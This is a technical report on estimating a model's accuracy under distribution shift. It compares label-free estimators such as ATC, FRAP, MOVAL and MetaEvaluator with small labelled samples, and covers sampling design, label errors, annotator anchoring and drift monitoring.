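*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy. Here 80% of source examples have high or medium confidence, so the threshold lies between medium and low. In the target, 70% of inputs are above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. This estimate is correct only if there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. In the source, each group makes up 10% of the examples, and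 ATC assumes that the two groups are also equal in size in the target.

Garg and colleagues analyse ATC in a simple model with two features, one that determines the class and one that merely correlates with it. They prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the strength of the correlation changes. If the first feature covers a narrower range in the target than in the source, ATC overestimates accuracy.

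*Importance weighting* gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. With the three levels as groups, each high-confidence source example gets a weight of 40/60 and each of the others gets 30/20. The weighted accuracy is $0.4 \times 95 + 0.3 \times 65 + 0.3 \times 50 = 72.5\%$. The method assumes covariate shift, or at least that accuracy within each group has not changed.

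Real inputs rarely fall into three neat groups, so newer versions learn the weights. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) introduces PAPE, which trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives a source example the probability $h$ of coming from the target, the example's weight is proportional to $h/(1-h)$. PAPE uses these weights to recalibrate the model's confidence for the target, then averages the recalibrated confidence. The paper proves that the error in the accuracy estimate cannot exceed the calibration error that remains on the target. This guarantee is useful if the calibration error is small, but measuring that error requires target labels.

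*Agreement between models* needs no confidence scores. The developer trains the same kind of model twice with different random seeds and uses the share of target inputs on which they agree as the accuracy estimate. This doubles the compute needed for training, and it fails when the models make the same mistakes, because it counts each shared mistake as a correct answer.

*Confidence optimal transport* (COT) compares the model's predicted probabilities on the target with the class proportions in the source. It estimates the error rate as the smallest total change that would turn one into the other, so the estimate can be wrong when the true class proportions change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a related method on radar, and most of that method's errors are below 10 points.

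In the example, the four estimates based on confidence range from 70% to 81.2%. If accuracy at each level of confidence is the same as in the source, the true accuracy is 72.5%, which importance weighting estimates exactly. If accuracy has instead dropped to 85%, 50% and 35% at the three levels, the unlabelled inputs look the same, but the true accuracy is 59.5% and the estimates are 10.5 to 21.7 points too high.

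### Learning the link from other shifts

A developer can try to learn the link between source and target instead of assuming one. The developer collects many shifted datasets that already have labels and records two things for each: the model's accuracy, and a set of numbers, called *shift descriptors*, that summarise how far the inputs have moved from the source. A regression fitted to these records can then predict accuracy on a new target from its descriptors alone. It should work to the extent that the new shift resembles the shifts it was fitted on.

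Garg and colleagues tested this limit with a regression on DoC, using Living-17, an image collection whose classes are broad kinds of animal. They fitted the regression on shifted images of subtypes the model had seen in training, then applied it to subtypes the model had not seen. For example, a model trained on brown bears might have to recognise polar bears. The regression cut DoC's mean absolute error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC without a regression did better, at 10.2.

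A regression of this kind normally serves one model. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, present MetaEvaluator, which they designed to estimate the accuracy of new models too. They apply it to image classification and to Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. It works as follows:

1. Pham and colleagues generated about 3.4 million questions with matching queries and 2.5 million labelled images, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. From these they drew 30,000 sets of 10,000 examples, each with a different shift.
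2. They ran a pool of reference models on such sets. For each model and set they recorded the true accuracy and three descriptors of how far the model's internal representation of the inputs had moved from that of its training data. One descriptor captures overall changes in mean and spread, another gives weight to rare examples, and another measures changes in particular directions.
3. They trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the descriptors and a *context vector*, a list of 512 numbers that represents the model under evaluation.
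4. For a new model, they keep the network fixed and adjust only the context vector, using the labelled synthetic data. They then compute the descriptors on the unlabelled target and read off the estimate.

The last step takes one to two minutes per model. MetaEvaluator needs no target labels, but it needs labelled synthetic data that resemble the target task and a pool of reference models that resemble the new model.

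### Measured errors, from 2022 to 2026

Garg and colleagues published a broad comparison in 2022 that is now mainly of historical interest. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The ATC column uses the version that measures confidence by how concentrated the predicted probabilities are.

| Data and shift | Average confidence | DoC | Importance weighting | Agreement | ATC |
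|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), newly collected images | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial noise and blur | 11.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects), natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial noise and blur | 8.5 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
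| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 (kinds of object), new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Every method did much worse when the target contained subtypes that were missing from training. These estimators all rely on the model's outputs, and a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence on a subtype it wasn't trained on.

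Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, try to get around this by also running the target images through CLIP, a general model trained on captioned images. Their method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's scores to match the original model's range of confidence, averages the two models' predictions, and measures how well the original model's predictions agree with the average. Like ATC, it then applies a threshold chosen on source data.

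Across 18 combinations of dataset and shift, FRAP's mean absolute error was 6.5 points. The next best was a version of COT with a threshold (6.7), followed by plain COT (7.7), ATC (8.5), average confidence (12.3), DoC (12.7), importance weighting (13.8) and agreement (14.9). A variant of FRAP with a different second model and a fixed rescaling reduced the error to 5.7. The second model's output seems to contribute less than one might expect. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with random numbers, the error was 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's.

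On some datasets, ATC did far worse in this comparison than in its own paper. Its error was 19.6 points instead of 4.9 on CIFAR-100 with noise and blur, and 12.7 instead of 2.9 on newly collected CIFAR-10 images. Li, Zhao and colleagues included models saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of the gap. On natural shifts of ImageNet the two papers nearly agree, with errors of 1.5 and 0.8 points. ATC therefore looks reliable on those shifts, but its error on CIFAR depends on details that a user could easily get wrong.

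*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested estimators on medical images. Its tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each predicted class and averages several measures of confidence. The researchers trained a skin-lesion classifier on one collection and applied it to seven others from different institutions. The estimates were off by an average of 20.8 points for raw average confidence, 15.3 for DoC, 8.3 for ATC and 3.9 for MOVAL.

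They also made a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes were rare in training, then tested on images from only the two rarest. Existing estimators were off by 27.0 points on average, and versions adjusted for each class were still off by 21.7. Other measures of performance are harder to estimate than accuracy. Across three classification tasks, MOVAL's average error was 3.1 points for accuracy, 14.8 for F1-score and 24.1 for precision.

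MetaEvaluator had a mean absolute error of 3.7 points on Text2SQL and 3.8 on images. Its error was 4.7 points for five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, that Pham and colleagues could observe only through their text outputs. The other methods in these tests had average errors of 9.6 to 17.9 points. MetaEvaluator's error rose from 3.1 points when at least three quarters of the tested architectures also appeared in the reference pool to 7.5 when fewer than a quarter did.

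Each of these papers introduces an estimator that has the lowest average error in the paper's own comparison. ATC, which had the lowest average error in its 2022 paper, has an average error of 8.5 points in one of the 2026 papers and more than 17 in another. Someone planning to use the newest method should expect a larger error than its paper reports.

### The break-even sample size

For a random labelled sample, the mean absolute error is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard error. Setting this equal to the mean absolute error (MAE) of a label-free estimator gives

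$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \text{MAE},$$

and squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives the *break-even sample size*:

$$n = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{\text{MAE}^2}.$$

At 70% accuracy the numerator is $0.6366 \times 0.21 = 0.134$. A label-free estimator with a mean absolute error of 10 points is then as accurate as a random sample of about 13 labelled examples, because $0.134/0.10^2 = 13.4$. An error of 5 points corresponds to about 53 labels, 3 points to about 150, and 1 point to about 1,340.

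The formula uses a normal approximation, which is doubtful for such small samples, but its results here are close to the exact values. It gives a mean absolute error of 10.1 points for 13 labels and 18.3 points for 4 labels, while exact binomial probabilities give 10.1 and 18.5.

The table below applies the formula to the published errors. The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes a true accuracy of 70% throughout.

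| Estimator and test | Source | Mean absolute error (points) | Break-even labels (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, ImageNet, natural shifts | Garg and colleagues | 0.8 | 2,090 |
| ATC, CIFAR-10, noise and blur | Garg and colleagues | 3.9 | 89 |
| ATC, Nonliving-26, new subtypes | Garg and colleagues | 18.3 | 4 |
| Average confidence, mean of 18 groups | Li, Zhao and colleagues | 12.3 | 9 |
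| ATC, mean of 18 groups | Li, Zhao and colleagues | 8.5 | 19 |
| FRAP with CLIP, mean of 18 groups | Li, Zhao and colleagues | 6.5 | 31 |
| FRAP with CLIP, worst group | Li, Zhao and colleagues | 12.4 | 9 |
| Agreement, worst group | Li, Zhao and colleagues | 31.3 | 1–2 |
| MOVAL, skin lesions | Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues | 3.9 | 88 |
| Adjustments for each class, two rarest classes only | Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues | 21.7 | 3 |
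| MetaEvaluator, images | Pham and colleagues | 3.8 | 95 |
| MetaEvaluator, few familiar architectures | Pham and colleagues | 7.5 | 24 |

The figures in the last column depend on the true accuracy, which differs from test to test. They are about a fifth higher at 50% accuracy and less than half as large at 90%. In either case, an evaluator who can label 100 random examples will usually get a smaller expected error from them than from any of these estimators, apart from cases like ATC on natural shifts of ImageNet.

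At the break-even size of 31 labels, a labelled sample has the same average error as FRAP. Halving that error takes about 125 labels.

### What the averages hide

An evaluator usually has one target, and an estimator's average error over many shifts may not predict its error on that target. FRAP's errors in the 18 groups ranged from 2.1 to 12.4 points. Its worst group was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where plain average confidence was off by only 2.0 points. Average confidence had one of the worst overall records in the comparison, so a user who picked an estimator by its average error would have chosen wrongly for MNIST.

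When a model's accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 31 randomly chosen labelled examples has an expected error of about 6.6 points, whatever the shift. About 5% of the time, the estimate will be off by more than 16 points, but the evaluator knows this in advance and can report the uncertainty as an interval.

Label-free estimators also tend to overestimate accuracy, which matters to anyone deciding whether a model is good enough to deploy, because overestimates let bad models through. In *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025), for models trained without techniques to make source and target look alike, average confidence was higher than the true accuracy on 90% of shifts, DoC on 84%, COT on 75% and ATC on 71%. When ATC was too high, it was off by 8.2 points on average, compared with 11.9 for average confidence. An estimate from a random labelled sample is about as likely to be too low as too high.

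Collecting more unlabelled data does not solve the problem. If the true accuracy in the three-level example is 59.5%, the ATC estimate is on average 10.5 points too high, however many unlabelled inputs it uses. More labelled source data also soon stops helping. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues found that MOVAL's estimates stabilised at around 60 source examples per class.

Most label-free methods also return a single number with no valid interval around it. An evaluator could compute an interval from the scatter of the confidence scores, but it would reflect only sampling error, the part of the error that shrinks with more data. Białek and colleagues say that PAPE can produce valid confidence intervals, which is plausible under its assumptions. But if the relation between inputs and labels changes, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true accuracy. Pham and colleagues list a calibrated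 interval among their aims for MetaEvaluator, but in their experiments they report average errors, not how often such an interval contains the true accuracy.

Some methods aim for a safe lower limit on accuracy instead. Mishra and Liu build on a technique that trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. The amount of disagreement gives a pessimistic estimate of the drop in accuracy. Their version, ODD, gives less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs.

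The tighter version of ODD's limit was below the true accuracy on 93% of shifts, with a mean absolute error of 11.9 points. More cautious versions of the two techniques stayed below it on 99 to 100% of shifts but were off by 25 to 28 points. These methods are less likely to overstate accuracy than the usual estimators, but a small labelled sample gives a comparable limit. At an observed accuracy of 70%, a one-sided 95% Wilson limit from 45 randomly chosen labelled examples is about 12 points below the observed figure, and it does not depend on the kind of shift.

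### When labels are slow, private or scarce

The break-even calculation assumes that the evaluator can get labels. Pham and colleagues describe a company that wants to use a new Text2SQL model on an internal database. The company has no questions with known correct queries, and writing them would take experts several weeks. Privacy rules may also prevent annotators from seeing the data, and some data change so quickly that labels are out of date by the time they arrive. In medicine, the only people qualified to label may be specialists with full schedules. If the decision cannot wait for labels, an estimate with an error of 5 or 10 points is much better than none.

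Some of these obstacles can be partly worked around. A bank that learns about loan defaults a year late cannot label this month's applications, but it can test a label-free estimator on last year's. If the estimator was badly wrong on those, the bank has little reason to trust it now. A good result is weaker evidence, because this year's shift may be of a different kind.

The number of *targets* is a strong argument for label-free methods. A company that monitors a model at 50 hospitals every week, with 100 labels each time, needs 260,000 labels a year. A label-free estimator can cover all the hospitals for almost nothing, and the company can spend its labels where something looks wrong. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend manual review or additional labelling in any of these cases:

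- the estimated performance falls below what the application requires;
- different measures of confidence give very different estimates;
- the estimated class proportions are far from those in the source data.

These triggers are sensible, but a model that makes wrong predictions with high confidence may set off none of them. The company should therefore also label some examples from hospitals where no trigger has gone off.

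Having many *models* to evaluate is a weaker argument for estimating accuracy without labels. Once an expert has diagnosed 100 X-rays, those diagnoses can be used to score one classifier or fifty. In Text2SQL, one correct query per question is enough to check the results of every model. Pham and colleagues compare MetaEvaluator's one to two minutes per model with about three hours for methods that retrain something for each new model, but scoring another model on an existing labelled sample is also quick. The argument is stronger when models write free text and a person has to judge every answer separately.

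A label-free estimate is sometimes better than a small labelled sample. On natural shifts of ImageNet, ATC has errors of 0.8 and 1.5 points, which a random sample would need about 2,090 and 610 labels to match at 70% accuracy. An evaluator whose target is a new collection of photographs of familiar objects might reasonably prefer ATC to a sample of 100. It is hard to know whether the target is of this kind, though, and a small labelled sample can help to find out.

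### Testing an estimator with 50 to 100 labels

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise users to check MOVAL on a small labelled sample from the target when the shift is severe, and to recalibrate it if necessary. They do not say how large the sample should be, but the binomial distribution shows what samples of different sizes can detect.

Suppose a label-free estimator puts accuracy at 70%. The evaluator labels 100 random target examples and rejects the estimate if the model gets 60 or fewer right, or 80 or more. If the true accuracy is 70%, this test wrongly rejects the estimate about 4% of the time. With 50 labels, the limits are 28 or fewer and 42 or more, and the error rate is again about 4%. The table shows how often the test rejects the estimate when it is too high.

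| True accuracy | Error of the estimate | Rejected with 50 labels | Rejected with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 points | 12% | 17% |
| 60% | 10 points | 33% | 54% |
| 55% | 15 points | 61% | 87% |
| 50% | 20 points | 84% | 98% |

With 100 labels, an evaluator will nearly always detect an error of 20 points, as in the worst cases above, but will miss an error of 10 points almost half the time. Passing the test therefore does not show that the estimator is accurate to within a few points. If 66 of the 100 answers are right, the evaluator should report 66%, with its interval of 56 to 75%, and add that the label-free estimate of 70% is consistent with it. A later section explains how to combine the two estimates.

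The evaluator should choose the estimator before looking at the labels. Someone who checks six estimators against the same 100 labels and keeps the one closest to the measured accuracy may be picking the one that best matches the sample's random error. If the chosen estimator fails the test and the evaluator uses the labels to recalibrate it, checking the new version requires fresh labels.

Testing an estimator on several targets gives more information about whether it can be trusted in general. Suppose a company labels 50 examples at each of ten hospitals and subtracts the labelled accuracy from the label-free estimate at each one. At 70% accuracy, a single difference has a standard error of 6.5 points, but the average of all ten has a standard error of only 2.0 points. An estimator that is 8 points too high on average would therefore be easy to detect. In Mishra and Liu's tests, ATC was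 too high by about that much in the cases where it overestimated accuracy.

The average size of these differences tends to overstate the estimator's error, because the labelled accuracy is itself uncertain. With 50 labels per hospital, even a perfect estimator would differ from the labelled accuracy by about 5 points on average. To correct for this, the company can average the squared differences and subtract the sampling variance, which is $6.5^2 \approx 42$. If the squared differences average 64, the estimator's typical error is about $\sqrt{64 - 42} = 4.7$ points, compared with 8 without the correction. With only ten hospitals this is a rough figure, and it applies to future hospitals only if they resemble the ones in the test.

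## Drawing and labelling the sample

The formulas so far assume random draws from the target and correct labels. The following procedure protects both:

1. Define the target population and the period.
2. List every example that belongs to it.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Draw from the list at random.
5. Label the examples without seeing the model's predictions.
6. Have a second person label part of the sample.
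7. Keep the sample out of training.

### From the target to a random draw

Suppose a hospital wants to know how accurate its pneumonia detector is on "new patients". The evaluator needs a rule for which X-rays count, such as "all chest X-rays of adults taken at our three sites from October to December". Without one, the sample tends to come from whatever is easiest to fetch. The evaluator can check the draw using the model's predictions, which can be computed for every X-ray, labelled or not. If the model flags 5% of all X-rays in the period but 15 of the 100 in the sample, something went wrong with the draw. A random sample of 100 would contain 15 or more flagged X-rays less than once in 5,000 draws.

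The list can have gaps, for example where the software failed to read a file. Comparing its length with an independent count, such as one from billing records, will show whether cases are missing. Gaps matter when the missing cases are unusual. If the model is 90% accurate on the listed X-rays but 50% accurate on the missing tenth, the sample will give an estimate of about 90% when the true accuracy is 86%.

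Annotators create the same gap when they skip hard cases. An example that nobody can label should stay in the sample. If 5 of 100 examples have no usable label and the model gets 80 of the other 95 right, the evaluator can report that the model gets between 80 and 85 of the 100 right.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letter and invoice. To test models on newer documents, they gathered 1,002 pages from other sources, covering 12 of the types, and included only unambiguous ones. SigLIP 2, a general image model that was not trained on the collection, classified 54.0% of the original test pages correctly and 93.1% of the new ones. Selecting only clear examples probably explains some of that gap. The new pages are useful for comparing models, but accuracy on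 them is not an estimate of accuracy on recent documents in general.

The audit also shows that duplicates can inflate measured accuracy. About 35% of the test pages had a copy or near-copy in the training data, often the same form filled in differently. After label corrections, the retrained models scored 0.9 to 3.1 points higher on the full test set than on the pages without copies. Image models not trained on this data showed no such consistent advantage, so the pages without copies were not simply harder. Standard tools for finding nearly identical images miss many of these pairs. Larson and Leach instead retrieved the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared their printed structure and text. This method found 83% of the true matches in a hand-checked set.

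Repeats that the model will receive in deployment should stay in the sample. If the same order form reaches the model a hundred times a day, those repeats are part of the target distribution, and removing them would change the accuracy being measured. Copies of training pages should be removed if the deployed model will not receive such copies.

The evaluator can shuffle the list by computer, save the order, and label from the top, which makes it easy to extend the sample later. If the evaluator instead took the first 100 X-rays of October, they could all come from one day and one machine.

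### Many images per patient, many turns per conversation

Labelling related examples together is often cheaper, because an annotator who has read a long conversation between a customer and a chatbot can judge ten of the chatbot's turns almost as quickly as one. But if the chatbot misunderstood the customer at the start, it probably got several turns wrong, so a second label from the same conversation adds less information than the first.

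Let $v = p(1-p)$ be the variance of one score and $\rho$ the correlation between two scores from the same group. The total of $m$ scores from one group contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho v$, so its variance is

$$mv + m(m-1)\rho v = mv\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which came up earlier for X-rays grouped by patient. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the number of independent labels with the same precision. With ten turns from each of ten conversations and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 100 labels are as precise as about 18 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 9.4 points, compared with 4.0 for 100 independent labels.

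| Labels per group | Worth of 100 labels, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 91 | 77 | 67 |
| 5 | 71 | 45 | 33 |
| 10 | 53 | 27 | 18 |
| 20 | 34 | 15 | 10 |

An evaluator can see the problem by comparing accuracy across conversations. If the turns were independent, accuracy per conversation would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. With $\rho = 0.5$ the standard deviation is about 30 points, and many conversations are almost entirely right or entirely wrong. If the conversations have equal numbers of turns, the evaluator can compute one accuracy per conversation and divide the standard deviation of those ten accuracies by $\sqrt{10}$. This gives the correct standard error of 9.4 points without an estimate of $\rho$.

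Taking one turn from each conversation avoids the design effect but can change what the sample measures. Suppose half the conversations have 2 turns and 90% accuracy, and the other half have 20 turns and 70% accuracy. Accuracy over all turns is 72%, but a sample with one turn from each conversation will average 80%. A random sample from a list of all turns will average 72%.

Drawing examples at random from the test set removes the design effect for accuracy on that set, but not for accuracy on future patients or customers. If a test set holds 20 X-rays from each of 50 patients and $\rho = 0.3$, then 100 X-rays drawn at random estimate accuracy on future patients about as precisely as 64 X-rays from separate patients. Labelling all 1,000 would raise that equivalent only to about 149.

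The same formula applies when a language model grades each answer several times. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

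### One example per class

Salvador and colleagues also tried a sample with one labelled example per class when they compared ways of selecting models. Such a sample gives every class the same weight, so on average it estimates balanced accuracy. The detector from earlier is right for 70% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, so its overall accuracy is 89% when 5% of patients are ill. Samples with one patient from each class will average 80%.

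The evaluator can correct the bias by weighting the accuracy in each class by that class's share of the target, which gives $0.05 \times 70 + 0.95 \times 90 = 89\%$. This requires knowing the target's class shares, which may also have shifted. With one patient per class, the reweighted estimate still has a standard error of 29 points, nearly all of it from the single healthy patient. With 50 patients per class, the standard error is 4.0 points, compared with 3.1 for 100 patients drawn at random. The equal split is better for estimating balanced accuracy, with a standard error of 3.9 points compared with about 10 for the random sample.

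The evaluator also has to know an example's class before choosing it, which is difficult in practice. Labelling at random until all 25 classes have turned up takes about 95 labels on average, even if the classes are equally common, and keeping only 25 of those labels would be wasteful.

### Labelling blind, and labelling twice

Showing annotators the model's answers and asking them to correct them can inflate the model's measured accuracy. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 paid annotators, who marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with labels suggested by a language model and others without. The suggestions did not save time. Taking the majority view of five annotators as the truth, the researchers found that GPT-4's F1-score was 0.47 against the unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its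 suggestions.

The task was subjective and the annotators were not experts, so the effect may be smaller for clear-cut questions. Still, 32 points is far more than the random error in any reasonably sized sample. The effect is also hard to notice because it makes the annotators look more reliable. The share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five annotators applied was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. A team that suspects this kind of influence can have new annotators label 50 of the examples blind and see whether the model's score drops.

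Language models used as annotators need the same protection. Duricic and Lacic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, added earlier verdicts to the background information given to a model. Wrong verdicts flipped 10.18% of its correct judgments. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore that information reduced the total effect, although the warning improved accuracy in one experiment.

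Labelling part of the sample twice shows how often annotators err, provided that they work independently. If each makes random errors at rate $e$ on a yes-or-no question, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

$$d = 2e(1-e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

A disagreement rate of 9.5% implies an error rate of 5%. If both annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher, and double labelling will not reveal it.

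### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The model scores a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong:

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy from the true 90% to 86% on average, whatever the sample size. With many classes the figure is nearer 85.5%, because a wrong label seldom matches a wrong prediction. The standard error falls to 4 points at about 75 labels, and beyond that it is smaller than the bias. A larger sample also makes the confidence interval less likely to contain the true accuracy. The 95% Wilson interval contains it about two thirds of the time with 100 labels, but only about 3% of the time with 1,000.

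Past that point, improving the labels helps more than adding examples. Suppose two people label each of 100 examples and a third settles their disagreements. This takes about 210 judgments and cuts the label error from 5% to 0.7%. The typical error in the accuracy estimate, including both bias and random error, is then 3.1 points. Using the same 210 judgments to label 210 examples once each gives 4.7 points.

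A label error rate of 5% would be low compared with those of several well-known test sets. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Larson and Leach found that 10.5% of the labels in their document collection were wrong, with rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. *SALUS* (2026) estimates an error rate of 37% for the development set of BIRD, a Text2SQL benchmark. It calculates that, at this rate, accuracy gaps below 5.09 points between two systems are not meaningful, and the top system cannot be distinguished from the next 20.

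Many of these errors have no simple correction. Larson and Leach found label errors on 4,317 test pages but could give only 1,166 of them a different category. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels in language-model benchmarks to errors copied from older benchmarks, questions with no single best answer, and automatic rules that accept the worse answer.

People also disagree about what counts as a correct label. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one class, while earlier projects had put the share between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues planned to set their guidelines in advance but had to revise them repeatedly. An evaluator with a budget of 200 labels can label 20 or 30 practice examples first and settle the definitions before starting on the sample.

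### Correcting for a known error rate

If the evaluator knows the label error rate $e$, and the errors are random, the calculation above runs backwards. With measured accuracy $m$, true accuracy on a yes-or-no question is

$$a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e} = \frac{0.86-0.05}{0.90} = 0.90.$$

The correction also divides the standard error by 0.9, which reduces precision as much as losing about a fifth of the labels would. The result is sensitive to $e$. If the evaluator wrongly believes that 10% of labels are wrong, the correction turns the same 86% into 95%. When $e$ comes from a careful check of 200 random labels, its standard error is 1.5 points, which adds about 1.4 points of uncertainty to the corrected accuracy.

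A grader may be too lenient or too strict, in which case one error rate is not enough. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and $\varepsilon_1$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If it accepts a share $s$ of all answers, the true accuracy is

$$a = \frac{s-\varepsilon_0}{1-\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_1}.$$

The smallest model that Zhang and Martinez tested accepted 78.6% of wrong answers, and its two error rates added up to 0.908. Correcting its verdicts would multiply their random error by about 11. The best model's two error rates added up to 0.094, so correcting its verdicts would increase their random error by only a tenth.

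Statistical models can estimate these rates from repeated verdicts, without human labels. The usual models treat the repeats as independent, and their 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the true value in all 42 settings that Zhang and Martinez tested. Zhang and Martinez's model accounts for correlation between repeats, and its intervals reached 90% coverage on the balanced test set.

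An automated judge's error rates measured on one dataset can be badly wrong for another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models often misclassify, and estimated from human labels that 36% of its labels are wrong. Estimates from automated judges ranged from 37% to 58% when corrected with the judges' error rates on other ImageNet image sets. When corrected with error rates measured against the human labels, the estimate was 40%.

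The assumption of random errors is the weakest part of the correction. In the example above, the model would score 85% if all the wrong labels fell on correct predictions, and 95% if they all matched its own mistakes. Such matches are common when a model learned from labels with the same faults. On the 1,166 pages that Larson and Leach recategorised, LayoutLMv3 predicted the old, wrong label 75.8% of the time and the right one 15.7%. Correcting the labels lowered its score by 0.2 points, although most other models trained on the collection gained. Similarly, new ImageNet labels that accept any class present in the image raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.1 points, but raised that of EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet labels, by only 0.05.

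Label errors can also look like distribution shift. If 5% of source labels and 10% of target labels are wrong at random, a model's measured accuracy will fall from 86% to 82% even though its true accuracy stays at 90%. Volkov and colleagues suspect a similar problem in ImageNet-V2, a newly collected counterpart to ImageNet. When two very different models agreed on an ImageNet image, they were wrong 4.7% of the time according to corrected labels. On ImageNet-V2, their shared answer contradicted the label 11.2% of the time, from which Volkov and colleagues infer that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. This assumes that shared mistakes are no more common on the new images, which is doubtful under a distribution shift. Relabelling one or two hundred randomly chosen images would test for label errors more directly.

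### Keeping the sample out of training

Target labels are scarce, so developers will want to train on them. After that, the model's score on those examples is a poor estimate of its accuracy on the rest of the target data. A clearly higher score on the old sample than on a fresh one from the same period is evidence that the labels leaked into training.

Developers can use the same label for testing and training if testing comes first. PORTAL, a system by Zhang and colleagues for choosing among prediction rules, fixes every rule's predictions before any label arrives, uses the labels to compare the rules, and only then trains the rules on them for later batches. On pictures in four styles, from photographs to sketches, the extra training raised accuracy from 59.68% to 72.64%. Each newly trained model then needs new labels for its own test.

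### When the target keeps moving

A labelled sample measures accuracy in the period it came from, so a large one-off sample quickly loses its advantage when accuracy is drifting. Suppose accuracy starts at 80% and falls by 1 point a month. A sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.0 points, which the drift equals after four months. A sample of 1,000 has a standard error of 1.3 points, which the drift equals in less than six weeks.

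The alternative is to label a few examples continuously and average over a recent window. A longer window contains more labels but lags further behind. With $r$ labels a month and accuracy changing by $g$ a month, a window of $w$ months has variance $p(1-p)/(rw)$ and a bias of $gw/2$. The expected squared error is smallest at

$$w = \left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{r g^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For 100 labels a month and a drift of 1 point a month, this gives about three months.

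| Window | Standard error (points) | Bias from lag (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 months | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Nobody knows the drift in advance, but the error changes fairly little near the best window length, so a window of two to six months would do reasonably well here. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, argued that continuous annotation can be too slow and costly, particularly when change is gradual. The objection is fair if every check needs its own large sample, but a moving window reuses recent labels.

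When concept shift changes the definition of a class, new labels will follow the new definition, but old labels in the window will be wrong. Relabelling 50 old examples under the current definition shows whether this has happened.

### Testing for a drop as labels arrive

Comparing two samples is less precise than measuring one. At 80% accuracy, the difference between last quarter's 100 labels and this quarter's has a standard error of 5.7 points. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore raises an alarm only if the measured drop is more than 9 points. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies a model for tabular data, uses 1,280 examples and counts a drop as harmful only if it exceeds 4.8 points. That threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality. At 80% accuracy, a threshold based on the standard error would be only about 2.6 points.

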